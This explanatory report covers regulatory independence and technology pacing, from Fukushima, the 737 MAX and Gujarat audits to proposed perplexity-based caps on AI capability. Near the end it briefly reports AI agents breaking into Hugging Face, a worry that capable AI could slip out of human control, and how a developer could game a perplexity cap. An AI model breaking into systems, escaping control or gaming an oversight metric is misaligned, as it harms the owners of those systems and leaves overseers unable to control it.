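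Until after the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary commission found that NISA and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all the plant's electricity. NISA did not require TEPCO to prepare for this. When new guidelines called for stronger structures, NISA left TEPCO to act on its own initiative. By March 2011, TEPCO had made none of the required reinforcements to the three reactors that later melted down.

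The commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It described the relationship between NISA and TEPCO as "regulatory capture", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. As a result, NISA's power to stop a reactor was of little use, and NISA did not use it. TEPCO's management also drew blame. A later review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) quotes the parliamentary finding that TEPCO had "a large influence on the government regulatory agencies".

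Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the parliamentary commission on the Fukushima disaster, attributed its deepest causes to Japanese culture, including "our reluctance to question authority". If he was right, a new regulator with the same kind of staff might behave much like the old one. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* reports the commission's view that regulation needed an "essential transformation process" for Japan to keep using nuclear power.

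In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent. Most of its first staff came from the old agencies, but the law restricted their return to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2013 the authority set standards that made operators prepare for larger tsunamis and a total loss of electricity, and no reactor could restart until it met them. The authority first refused a restart under those standards in November 2024, because it could not rule out an active fault under the Tsuruga 2 reactor.

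The new authority has plainly been stricter than NISA. It is harder to say how much of the difference comes from its independence, because Fukushima also turned much of the Japanese public against nuclear power and might have made NISA stricter too. Even so, one clear advantage of the reform is that nobody at the authority has to explain a safety decision to a minister whose energy plan it disrupts.

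### Boeing employees checked Boeing's aircraft

A regulator can be legally independent and still hand much of its work to the company it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to check on its behalf. Under rules it adopted in 2005, large companies choose and manage these employees. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw the work of about 1,500 of them.

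The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing let MCAS move the tail about four times as far as first planned and act on a reading from a single sensor. By then the FAA had handed approval of the software to Boeing, and some FAA officials did not know how powerful it had become. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings led MCAS to push two airliners into dives that their pilots could not stop, killing 346 people.

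An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. A U.S. House committee later published a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did the FAA's checks. These employees legally worked for the FAA, but Boeing decided their pay and promotion. Of those who replied, 39% reported possible undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

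Delegation was only part of the problem. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, which led the FAA to leave the software out of pilots' manuals. The FAA officials had done this work themselves and lacked only the facts. After the first crash, the FAA's independent staff estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime unless Boeing changed the software. This alarming estimate was reasonably accurate, but the agency did not act on it strongly enough. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the change.

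Defenders of delegation can point out that accidents on scheduled US airlines killed only one passenger from March 2009 to the end of 2018. Company engineers know their aircraft better than officials do, and sending every drawing to the FAA would slow all design changes, including those that improve safety. In December 2020 Congress kept the system but gave the FAA power to approve the people companies choose. The same law extended protection against retaliation to manufacturers' employees who report safety problems.

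### The Gujarat experiment

Disasters can show that a check failed, but they seldom show what a more independent check would have found. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured this in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were hired and paid, and then measured the pollution themselves.

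Since 1996, a court order had required the more polluting factories in Gujarat to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the factory's air and water pollution in three seasons and sent the results to the regulator. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the factory still chose and paid its auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

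The study covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. Chance decided which of them entered the reformed system, and 233 did. The reform made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of measuring.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned without warning to recheck 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
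- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system the audits were badly wrong. The researchers sent the same engineers to a sample of the other factories, a check the auditors did not expect. The auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, the auditors reported about 85% of readings within the limits and the engineers found 56%, so roughly 29% of the readings were false reports of compliance.

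Under the reform, auditors were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution when the central fund paid them than when the factory did. This rules out the explanation that the reform merely attracted more honest firms. It also counts against the argument by the psychologist Max Bazerman and colleagues that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client, since the auditors' incentives made most of the difference in Gujarat. Some false reporting continued under the reform, with 39% of the auditors' soot and dust readings falling just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

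About six months after the last audits, factories under the reform also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions.

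The way the regulator punished factories explains this pattern. It rarely took severe action against a factory slightly over a limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or ordered its power cut off. Honest audits reduced pollution by making these penalties more likely for the worst polluters. In a companion experiment, the regulator inspected some factories twice as often, but their compliance improved only slightly, partly because the extra random visits found fewer extreme polluters than visits to factories that officials chose.

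Duflo and colleagues cannot say which of the four changes mattered most, because each factory got the whole package. They think the changes depended on each other. Without rechecks, auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing figures. Without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still have won customers. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, and auditors who had recently been rechecked also became more accurate at factories outside the reform. These are clues about the separate effects, but they don't come from random assignment, so they are less reliable than the main result. The researchers also followed the reform for only two years, and warn that the engineers who did the rechecks might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

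Applying the result to irreversible risks is even harder. The reform relied on measuring the same chimney again, which gave the regulator a correct answer to compare with the auditor's. No similar check was possible for the 1999 safety report on Brookhaven's collider, because the machine's safe record can't show how small the risk was. Without such a check, an overseer can't tell who was accurate, so it can't pay a bonus for accuracy.

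Random assignment and central payment do not require a known answer, so an overseer could also use them for rare disasters. A second team could recheck the measurable parts of a safety case, such as whether a laboratory's air filters catch particles or whether an aircraft's software ignores a broken sensor. Rechecking would not work for the overall probability of disaster, because the second team might share the first team's mistaken theory.

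Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth about $7,300, though they call these numbers "far from definitive".

### Who pays for a credit rating?

The Gujarat auditors were small firms that charged a few hundred dollars. Large, famous firms might do more to protect their reputations, and credit rating agencies are a good test of this. These agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and a handful of them dominate the market. Investors once paid for the ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the borrowers, who want high ratings.

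Moody's began charging issuers before Standard & Poor's did, and John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used the gap to compare the two agencies in a 2012 article. While Standard & Poor's still charged investors, it gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After it began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's, mainly for bonds that promised larger fees or were of lower quality. In later research cited by Duflo and colleagues, Günter Strobl and Han Xia found a similar pattern when they compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

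Higher ratings are not necessarily wrong. Investors also have interests, since those who already own a bond lose money when an agency downgrades it. The best evidence on accuracy comes from John Griffin and Dragon Tang's study of one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans that banks divide up and sell. The team that monitored existing deals made more accurate judgements than the team that rated new ones and dealt with paying clients, and the size of the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Distance from clients therefore seems to have helped even inside one company.

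Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply multinational companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, and when they had inspected the factory before. The study is observational, and factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways, but its findings agree with the experiment's, even though the markets are very different.

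Lawmakers have known about the problem but seldom dealt with it directly. After accounting scandals in 2001 and 2002, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission recommended requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board to assign rating agencies to certain complex securities, but the final law required only a study. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

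### Overseers of new biology

Stigler's theory and the Gujarat experiment both concern established industries. Bodies that oversee new science have to judge work that few people understand, often before anyone knows whether it is dangerous. Gunashekar and colleagues describe two such bodies that lasted for decades.

After the second Asilomar conference, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up a committee to review experiments with recombinant DNA. The NIH also funded much of this research, so it both promoted and checked the work, as the Atomic Energy Commission had with nuclear power. Most of the committee's first members were bacterial geneticists. From 1978, a government rule reserved about a third of the seats for non-scientists. The committee could only advise, but the NIH could withdraw its grants from any institution that broke the guidelines. The committee met in public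 and relaxed its rules as evidence of safety built up.

The committee's limits became clear in 1999, when 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial. He had a rare genetic disorder that diet and medicine were controlling. Investigators found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a change in how doctors gave patients the virus that carried the new gene, but had not told the committee. Researchers in earlier trials had also reported serious side effects to the FDA but not to the committee. The FDA had the power to stop the trial but kept these reports confidential, while the committee would have discussed them in public.

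Gunashekar and colleagues treat Congress's decision not to legislate as a sign that the committee worked well. This is weak evidence, since legislators might also decline to regulate a field because its researchers lobbied them or because nothing had yet gone wrong. The committee also had no authority over some privately funded research, and in 1980 it emerged that an American scientist had tried gene therapy in Israel and Italy to avoid its review.

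Britain replaced voluntary oversight of fertility treatment and embryo research with a regulator that has legal power. Two professional bodies had set up a voluntary licensing authority in 1985, but critics said it could not put enough pressure on clinics. In 1990 Parliament created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Clinics and laboratories need its licence to treat patients, store embryos or experiment on them, and it can withdraw that licence. Researchers may not keep an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. The authority takes advice from scientists, but its chair cannot be a scientist, and its members have included lawyers, accountants and people who have had fertility problems.

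The HFEA had the legal power to inspect its 119 licensed centres, but in the financial year 2001–02 it visited only 11, five of which had reported fewer treatments than they had carried out. The campaign group Comment on Reproductive Ethics also questioned its impartiality, objecting that none of its members opposed assisted reproduction in principle. A supporter could answer that Parliament had already decided to allow assisted reproduction, and that members who rejected it entirely could not judge individual applications fairly. That answer would not work in a field where the legislature has not yet decided whether to allow the activity.

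Some outside checks come from people with no official role. Danish doctors built a database in 2003 to collect patients' records for four diseases. By 2009 it covered about 700 diagnoses, and nobody had checked whether the law still allowed it. The regional authorities and the doctors' organisation that governed it both had uses for the data. Family doctors who read the contracts and policy papers raised the alarm publicly, and more than 20,000 patients asked to leave. The unit that ran the database commissioned a review from a state institute only after this criticism. Although the unit was paying for the review, the institute found that the wider collection had no legal basis, and the database closed.

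RAND and the charity Wellcome, which paid for the study, chose the ten cases together from expert suggestions and online searches. They did not compare each technology with a similar one that had no overseer, so their eight lessons, such as making each body's role clear and changing the rules as evidence arrives, are sensible but have little proof behind them. Gunashekar and colleagues also warn that the lessons can conflict, since a body that consults the public widely will find it harder to act quickly.

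Public support can save an overseer from abolition. In 1996 the director of the NIH announced plans to abolish the recombinant DNA committee, but kept a smaller version after people protested. In 2010 the British government listed the HFEA among 192 public bodies that it might close to save money, and the HFEA survived because enough people objected.

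## When should an overseer step in, and how fast should a technology be allowed to grow?

Japan's parliament appointed the Fukushima commission only after the accident, but if an overseer steps in much earlier, nobody yet knows which harm to look for. David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described this timing problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

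Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. Later they know the effects, but by then, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Today the pollution is easy to measure, but roads, suburbs and the oil industry have grown up around the car, so changing the car means changing them too.

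The dilemma is only partial, because people can foresee some effects of a technology before it spreads. Leaded petrol was hard to remove once most American cars ran on it, but William Mansfield Clark had warned about lead dust before it went on sale. Croy similarly argues that people in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than their great-grandparents could forecast those of the petrol car. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds that the risks that are harder to manage include newly discovered ways of causing harm, risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an invention, and broad technologies with poorly defined capabilities. AI fits all three descriptions to some extent.

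### Collingridge wanted decisions that people could correct

Collingridge agreed with the philosopher Karl Popper that nobody can prove a decision right in advance. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem, and concluded that people should prefer decisions they can easily correct. A decision is correctable in his sense if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake does little damage before they fix it.

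Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain how to apply this advice. Governments should keep several technical options open so that they don't depend on one. If nobody knows what it would cost to reverse a choice, they should prefer the option with low fixed costs, since abandoning it will lose less money. Collingridge distrusted projects with very large units, long construction times and specialised infrastructure, and his case studies included nuclear power, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle.

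He also described how acting on a mistake can conceal it. If energy planners forecast too much demand and build power stations to meet it, consumers use more because supply is plentiful, and the forecast then looks correct. Such mistakes can be harder to find when a few experts dominate research in a field. Genus and Stirling call this the "Kehoe" problem, after Robert Kehoe, the Ethyl scientist whose work on lead went largely unchallenged for decades.

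Keeping a technology correctable costs money. For example, many small power stations may cost more to run than a few big ones. Croy's main objection is that nobody can estimate this cost when it matters. An engineer who could not foresee air pollution in 1908 could not have worked out the cost of monitoring it, so the advice to "stay correctable" would not have told the engineer how much to spend. Some mistakes are also too trivial to justify the expense, and when a problem is urgent, as in the search for an AIDS treatment, a less flexible approach may be better. Croy would accept a weaker rule, that at least some of the options under development should be correctable.

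This objection is strongest when people know nothing about the possible harm. An overseer with a rough idea of how likely and how large a harm is can do better than to follow a general preference for flexibility, and can calculate how long to hold a technology back.

### A firm that bears half the harm starts too early

In the earlier two-period example of quasi-option value (the value of keeping a choice open), a technology brings a gain of 10 in each period with probability 0.7 and a loss of 20 otherwise. As before, nobody can withdraw it, and everyone learns after the first period whether it brings gains or losses, even if nobody has started using it.

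This time, however, one firm decides when to start. It receives all of the gains but bears only half of the harm.

| Choice | Value to society | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 = 2 | 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = 8 |
| Wait one period, then start only if good | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |

The firm will start now, although society would be better off if it waited. An overseer can prevent this with a temporary cap, which here means banning all use in the first period and lifting the ban if the technology turns out to be good. The cap lowers the firm's payoff by 1 and raises the payoff to society as a whole by 5.

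In this example, an overseer is needed when p, again the probability that the technology is good, is between 67% and 80%. Starting now is better for the firm when p is above 67%, but better for society only when p is above 80%. Below 67% the firm will choose to wait anyway, and above 80% a cap would only delay something worthwhile. The range widens as the firm's share of the harm shrinks. A firm that bears a quarter of the harm will start when p is above 50%, and one that bears a tenth will start when p is above 29%.

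### Adaptive speed limits

In practice, an overseer would rarely know how much of the harm a firm expects to bear, or what the firm will learn next. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo conclude that the best policy under these conditions is for the regulator to cap how far a firm may scale up a technology by each date, and to revise the cap as evidence arrives.

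Firms in their model learn in two ways. They learn by doing, because a larger scale reveals more about a technology, but they cannot scale down again. They also learn by waiting, because some information arrives with time, but waiting delays the gains. The two can interact, since a side effect may become visible only when many people have used a product for many years. The main assumptions are these:

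- The technology is either good or bad, and the firm and the regulator begin with the same estimate of the odds.
- At each date t the firm chooses a scale ℓₜ, which can stay the same or rise but never fall.
- Society's payoff v rises with scale if the technology is good and falls with scale if it is bad.
- The firm's payoff is g(v), where g is an increasing, convex function and g(0) = 0. In plain terms, the firm agrees with society about what is good and bad but gives relatively more weight to gains, or less to harms. A firm that bears half the harm fits this description.
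- The firm always knows at least as much as the regulator. The regulator does not know what else the firm might learn, or which function g describes it.
- The regulator can observe the scale and enforce a limit on it.

To set the limit, the regulator works out what scales it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information. This gives a path of limits ℓ̄₁ ≤ ℓ̄₂ ≤ … ≤ ℓ̄_T, where each limit depends on what the regulator has learned by then. At date t, the firm may choose any scale up to ℓ̄ₜ without paying a tax, but it may not exceed ℓ̄ₜ.

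Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no policy, whether it uses taxes, subsidies or limits, has a better worst case than the adaptive speed limit. A policy's worst case is how society would do on average if the firm had the most harmful combination of knowledge and preferences that the assumptions allow.

No policy can guarantee a better outcome than the regulator's own best plan, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator does not. The harder part of the proof is showing that the speed limit always does at least as well as that plan. A firm under the limit can depart from the plan only by going slower. It does so only if its private information makes caution worthwhile, and since it takes harm less seriously than society does, society must want that caution at least as much. In the example, a firm that bears half the harm waits only when p is below 67%, and society always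 prefers to wait at those odds.

The guarantee depends on how much the regulator can learn. In the example, a regulator who discovers the truth after one period can guarantee society 7. One who would learn nothing by waiting should let the firm start at once, and can guarantee only 2. The regulator's ability to understand the evidence is therefore worth 5 here, which is a reason to pay for expert staff.

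### Why not use a tax?

A tax could do the same job if the regulator knew how much of the harm the firm would bear. In the example, a tax of 4 on starting in the first period would make a firm that bears half the harm wait until p exceeds 80%, which is the best threshold for society. But if the firm bears only a quarter of the harm, the same tax would let it start once p exceeds 70%. Private good news that raised its estimate from 70% to 75% would then lead it to start, at an expected loss to society of 2.5 compared with waiting.

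Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), shows that society's worst-case loss has no upper bound under a wide class of policies without a hard limit, including a constant tax on each unit of development. This can happen when a firm that sees no disaster grows slightly more optimistic at each step, just enough to continue, though society would stop if it held the same belief. The pattern is plausible for technologies with rare, extreme harms, such as an engineered pandemic, because people would see no disaster for a long time even if the danger were real.

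A hard limit can delay a beneficial technology. Suppose the firm has good private evidence that p is 95%. Society would gain 7.5 if the firm started immediately, but the cap forbids this until the regulator has seen evidence too. The theorem ranks policies by their worst outcomes. Someone who cares more about the average outcome, or who trusts a firm to report its evidence honestly, might reasonably choose a tax.

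### A limit that the regulator will keep to

The second theorem is about whether the overseer will carry out its policy. Suppose an overseer announces a ten-year ban to make firms more cautious, and after three years the evidence shows that the technology is safe. The overseer will then want to lift the ban, and firms that expect this will ignore the announcement.

A policy is time-consistent if, at every date, no other policy for the remaining dates would be at least as good whatever the firm knows and wants, and better in some cases. Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that, when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy with the best worst-case outcome. Any other policy with an equally good worst case must impose the same cap, but it could also reward firms for moving closer to the cap. Such a reward would encourage a firm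 to continue after bad news, so the regulator would later want to cancel it.

The proof assumes a regulator who wants what society wants, but real regulators may not. Japan's old nuclear regulator, for example, left TEPCO to decide for itself about stronger structures. A regulator captured by industry would raise the cap too soon, and one held responsible only for accidents might never raise it.

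The two theorems also hold if people can make the technology safer over time, as well as learn about it. Koh and Sanguanmoo model this by letting a bad technology turn good at some rate, which is lower at larger scales because widespread harms are harder to fix. Waiting then has an additional benefit, so the cap rises more slowly at first.

### How slow should adoption be?

Koh and Sanguanmoo don't estimate how fast any actual technology should spread. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) give illustrative numbers in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology can replace an old one in every sector of the economy and improves faster, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. People learn about this risk only as time passes, and each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

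In the main example, the technology starts with a 20% chance of being disastrous, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. Half of the sectors that had adopted it could not switch back, and each would suffer damage of one to five times its output. If no disaster occurs, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. The best policy is for the least dangerous sectors to adopt the technology first, and for adoption to start slowly and speed up later.

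Acemoglu and Lensman found that a technology that improves faster should, in the long run, spread more slowly. When the old technology grows by 2% a year, full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. The damage from misuse grows with the technology's power, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses little of them. The first sectors, however, should adopt sooner when the technology improves faster, after about 9 years rather than 18 by their formula. When the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

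Unregulated firms adopt a new technology too early because they ignore part of the damage it does. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order, as when AI-generated disinformation harms democracy but is profitable for social media companies. A single tax on all sectors can delay adoption but can't change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest letting low-risk sectors choose freely and barring the most dangerous ones from using the technology until it has a safer record.

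The numbers of years depend on guesses. The 20% is double the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, because the model also covers lesser misuses. The assumption that time alone reveals the danger matters even more. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people discover harms only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Faster adoption can then be safer, particularly if people can reverse it.

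The two-period example shows how much this matters. The table assumes that when only use reveals the harm, the chance of spotting it in the first period equals the scale of use, so use at half of full scale gives a 50% chance.

| How people find out | Can they withdraw? | Best scale in the first period | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| With time alone | Yes | Full | 8 |
| With time alone | No | None | 7 |
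| Only through use | Yes | Full | 8 |
| Only through use | No | About 58% of full scale | About 3 |

When people can withdraw a technology and can learn whether it is harmful only by using it, even a fairly pessimistic overseer should let it start. A single period of use is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 33%, but the opportunity to learn and then continue raises this threshold to 50%. The last row is the hard case because the only way to find the harm is to risk making some of it permanent. A better test helps a great deal, since the small but conclusive trial in the earlier example was worth 6.5.

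### What would a cap on AI limit?

In its May 2023 statement *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI raised the possibility of a collective agreement to limit growth in the most advanced AI capabilities to "a certain rate per year". In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called for slower development because advances could outpace researchers' ability to understand and control AI systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*.

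On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027. Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They said that a developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They argued that even a system that shared human aims perfectly might slip out of human control if people could no longer understand it. Altman described the plan as "a high-level idea" in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

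This resembles an adaptive speed limit, since the cap would rise as the evidence improved. But applying Koh and Sanguanmoo's model requires someone to decide what counts as scale, and the model supports caution most strongly for steps that nobody can reverse. A company can withdraw an AI model it offers only through its own online service, but it cannot recall published weights or make rivals forget a training method they have learned. A cap on the number of customers would therefore restrict something largely reversible. Altman and Brockman would cap capability instead, because they think a sufficiently capable system might prevent people from withdrawing it.

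### Perplexity as a yardstick

Altman and Brockman want to base the limits on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If a model gave the actual next token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the product would be 1/16, whose square root is 1/4, and the perplexity would be 1 divided by that, or 4. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as somebody choosing among four equally likely options. In general, for N tokens with predicted probabilities p₁ to p_N,

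perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A lower score means better prediction. OpenAI calls this score the closest approximation it has to a model's IQ. A single number would be easier to write into an agreement than a phrase such as "dangerous capabilities".

The number has serious weaknesses as a legal limit. It depends on the test text and on how the model divides that text into tokens. Pachocki himself accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected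 a perplexity limit to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

Kaplan objects to the assumption that the regulator can observe scale. If a developer can make its model more dangerous without changing its perplexity, it can obey the cap and still take the risk the cap was supposed to prevent. A limit on several measures at once, including the computing power used in all stages of training, would be harder to evade. It would also need more inspection, and companies could lobby over which measures to include.

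### Who measures, and who raises the limit?

OpenAI published its perplexity scores over time, but they come from its own internal code, and InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify them. Pachocki said that progress such as a better tool for monitoring models might justify raising the limit. In his proposal, he did not specify the exact milestone, how it would be measured or who would confirm it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters.

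One advantage of a cap is that Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator does not need the firm to report its private beliefs truthfully. The regulator must still observe the true scale and form its own opinion of the danger. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company with access similar to that of its staff, could check the scores, but somebody without a stake in the company's growth would still have to decide whether the safeguards were good enough to raise the limit.

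If the companies made that decision together, they might choose badly even if they measured everything honestly. Firms that each bore half the harm in the two-period example would vote to start at once, since 8 is more than 7. Altman and Brockman accept that society should decide how far AI may surpass people, but they don't say how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to democratic debate to settle what the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them.

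When to impose a cap is also open to dispute. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 call for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments looked premature, because more powerful systems had since done no significant harm and had taught people a great deal. The next month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident shows how quickly the evidence behind a cap can change, though it does not prove that a pause in 2023 would have been wise.

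### What if rivals ignore the cap?

Koh and Sanguanmoo's model has one firm and a regulator who can stop it. If a cap restricts only some firms, the result depends on how the harm arises. Suppose two firms would each supply half of the technology in the two-period example, and a cap makes one wait while the other starts.

If the harm is proportional to use, as with many kinds of pollution, capping one firm gives society a value of 4.5, compared with 7 if both firms are capped and 2 if neither is. If a single user is enough to cause the full harm, as with an organism that spreads by itself, the value of capping one firm falls to −1.5. This is worse than no cap because society still suffers all of the danger and loses part of the benefit.

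People who fear pollution-like harms from AI, such as a gradual build-up of disinformation, can therefore support limits that cover only one country or a few companies. Those who fear that a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe have more reason to insist that every capable developer accept the limits. They could still favour a partial cap if it made other developers more likely to join, or if it covered every developer near the dangerous level.

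Companies have slowed down alone, but only briefly. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called a "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. On 29 September leaders of six companies, including these two, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. President Donald Trump called it "morally binding", and it relies mainly on self-regulation, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. A company that broke it would lose some reputation, which may matter less to the company than getting ahead.

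### Agreeing to slow down may be illegal

Competitors who agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law, which exists partly to stop companies from restricting supply at their customers' expense. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

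The subscribers' complaint makes some economic sense, whatever its legal merits. A joint slowdown could protect the leading companies from newcomers and let them charge more for old models, and customers could not easily tell whether the companies were acting out of caution. But the threat of such lawsuits discourages the agreements that companies would need to stop racing each other. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

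If a public body set the cap, much of this difficulty would disappear, because each company would be obeying a rule rather than bargaining with its competitors. The body could also consider customers' interest in cheaper and better models, which companies negotiating in private have little reason to protect. On 30 November, the day Altman and Brockman published their proposal, Amodei called for legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced AI.

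## What does oversight cost, and can it do lasting harm itself?

Any overseer that can hold back a dangerous technology will sometimes hold back a useful one. Critics of oversight argue that this loss is often larger than the harm prevented, and that the public hardly notices it. The best evidence comes from medicine. Since 1938, the United States has required companies to show that their new drugs are safe. It tightened the rules sharply in 1962, which let economists compare the years before and after.

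### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Thalidomide was a sedative that many women took for morning sickness around 1960. It could stop an unborn child's arms and legs from growing, and it harmed at least 10,000 children worldwide, according to the O'Neill Institute at Georgetown University. When the company William S. Merrell applied to sell it in the United States, Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence of safety. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia traced the birth defects to the drug, and Merrell withdrew its application. *Two Thalidomide Disasters* (Hooper and Henderson, 2024) counts 12 American victims, and Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* estimates 17.

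The near disaster helped to pass a pending bill, the Kefauver–Harris Amendments, as the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* recounts. The new law made companies prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. It also removed the FDA's deadline for objecting to a drug and gave the agency control over how companies tested drugs on people.

Hooper and Henderson call this law a second and bigger disaster. They point out that thalidomide did work as a sedative, and that the FDA could already have rejected it as unsafe under the 1938 law. Even the new rules might have missed the danger, because the strain of rodent that would have revealed it was not in common use. They also repeat a former colleague's story that Kelsey delayed partly because she had misplaced some of Merrell's papers.

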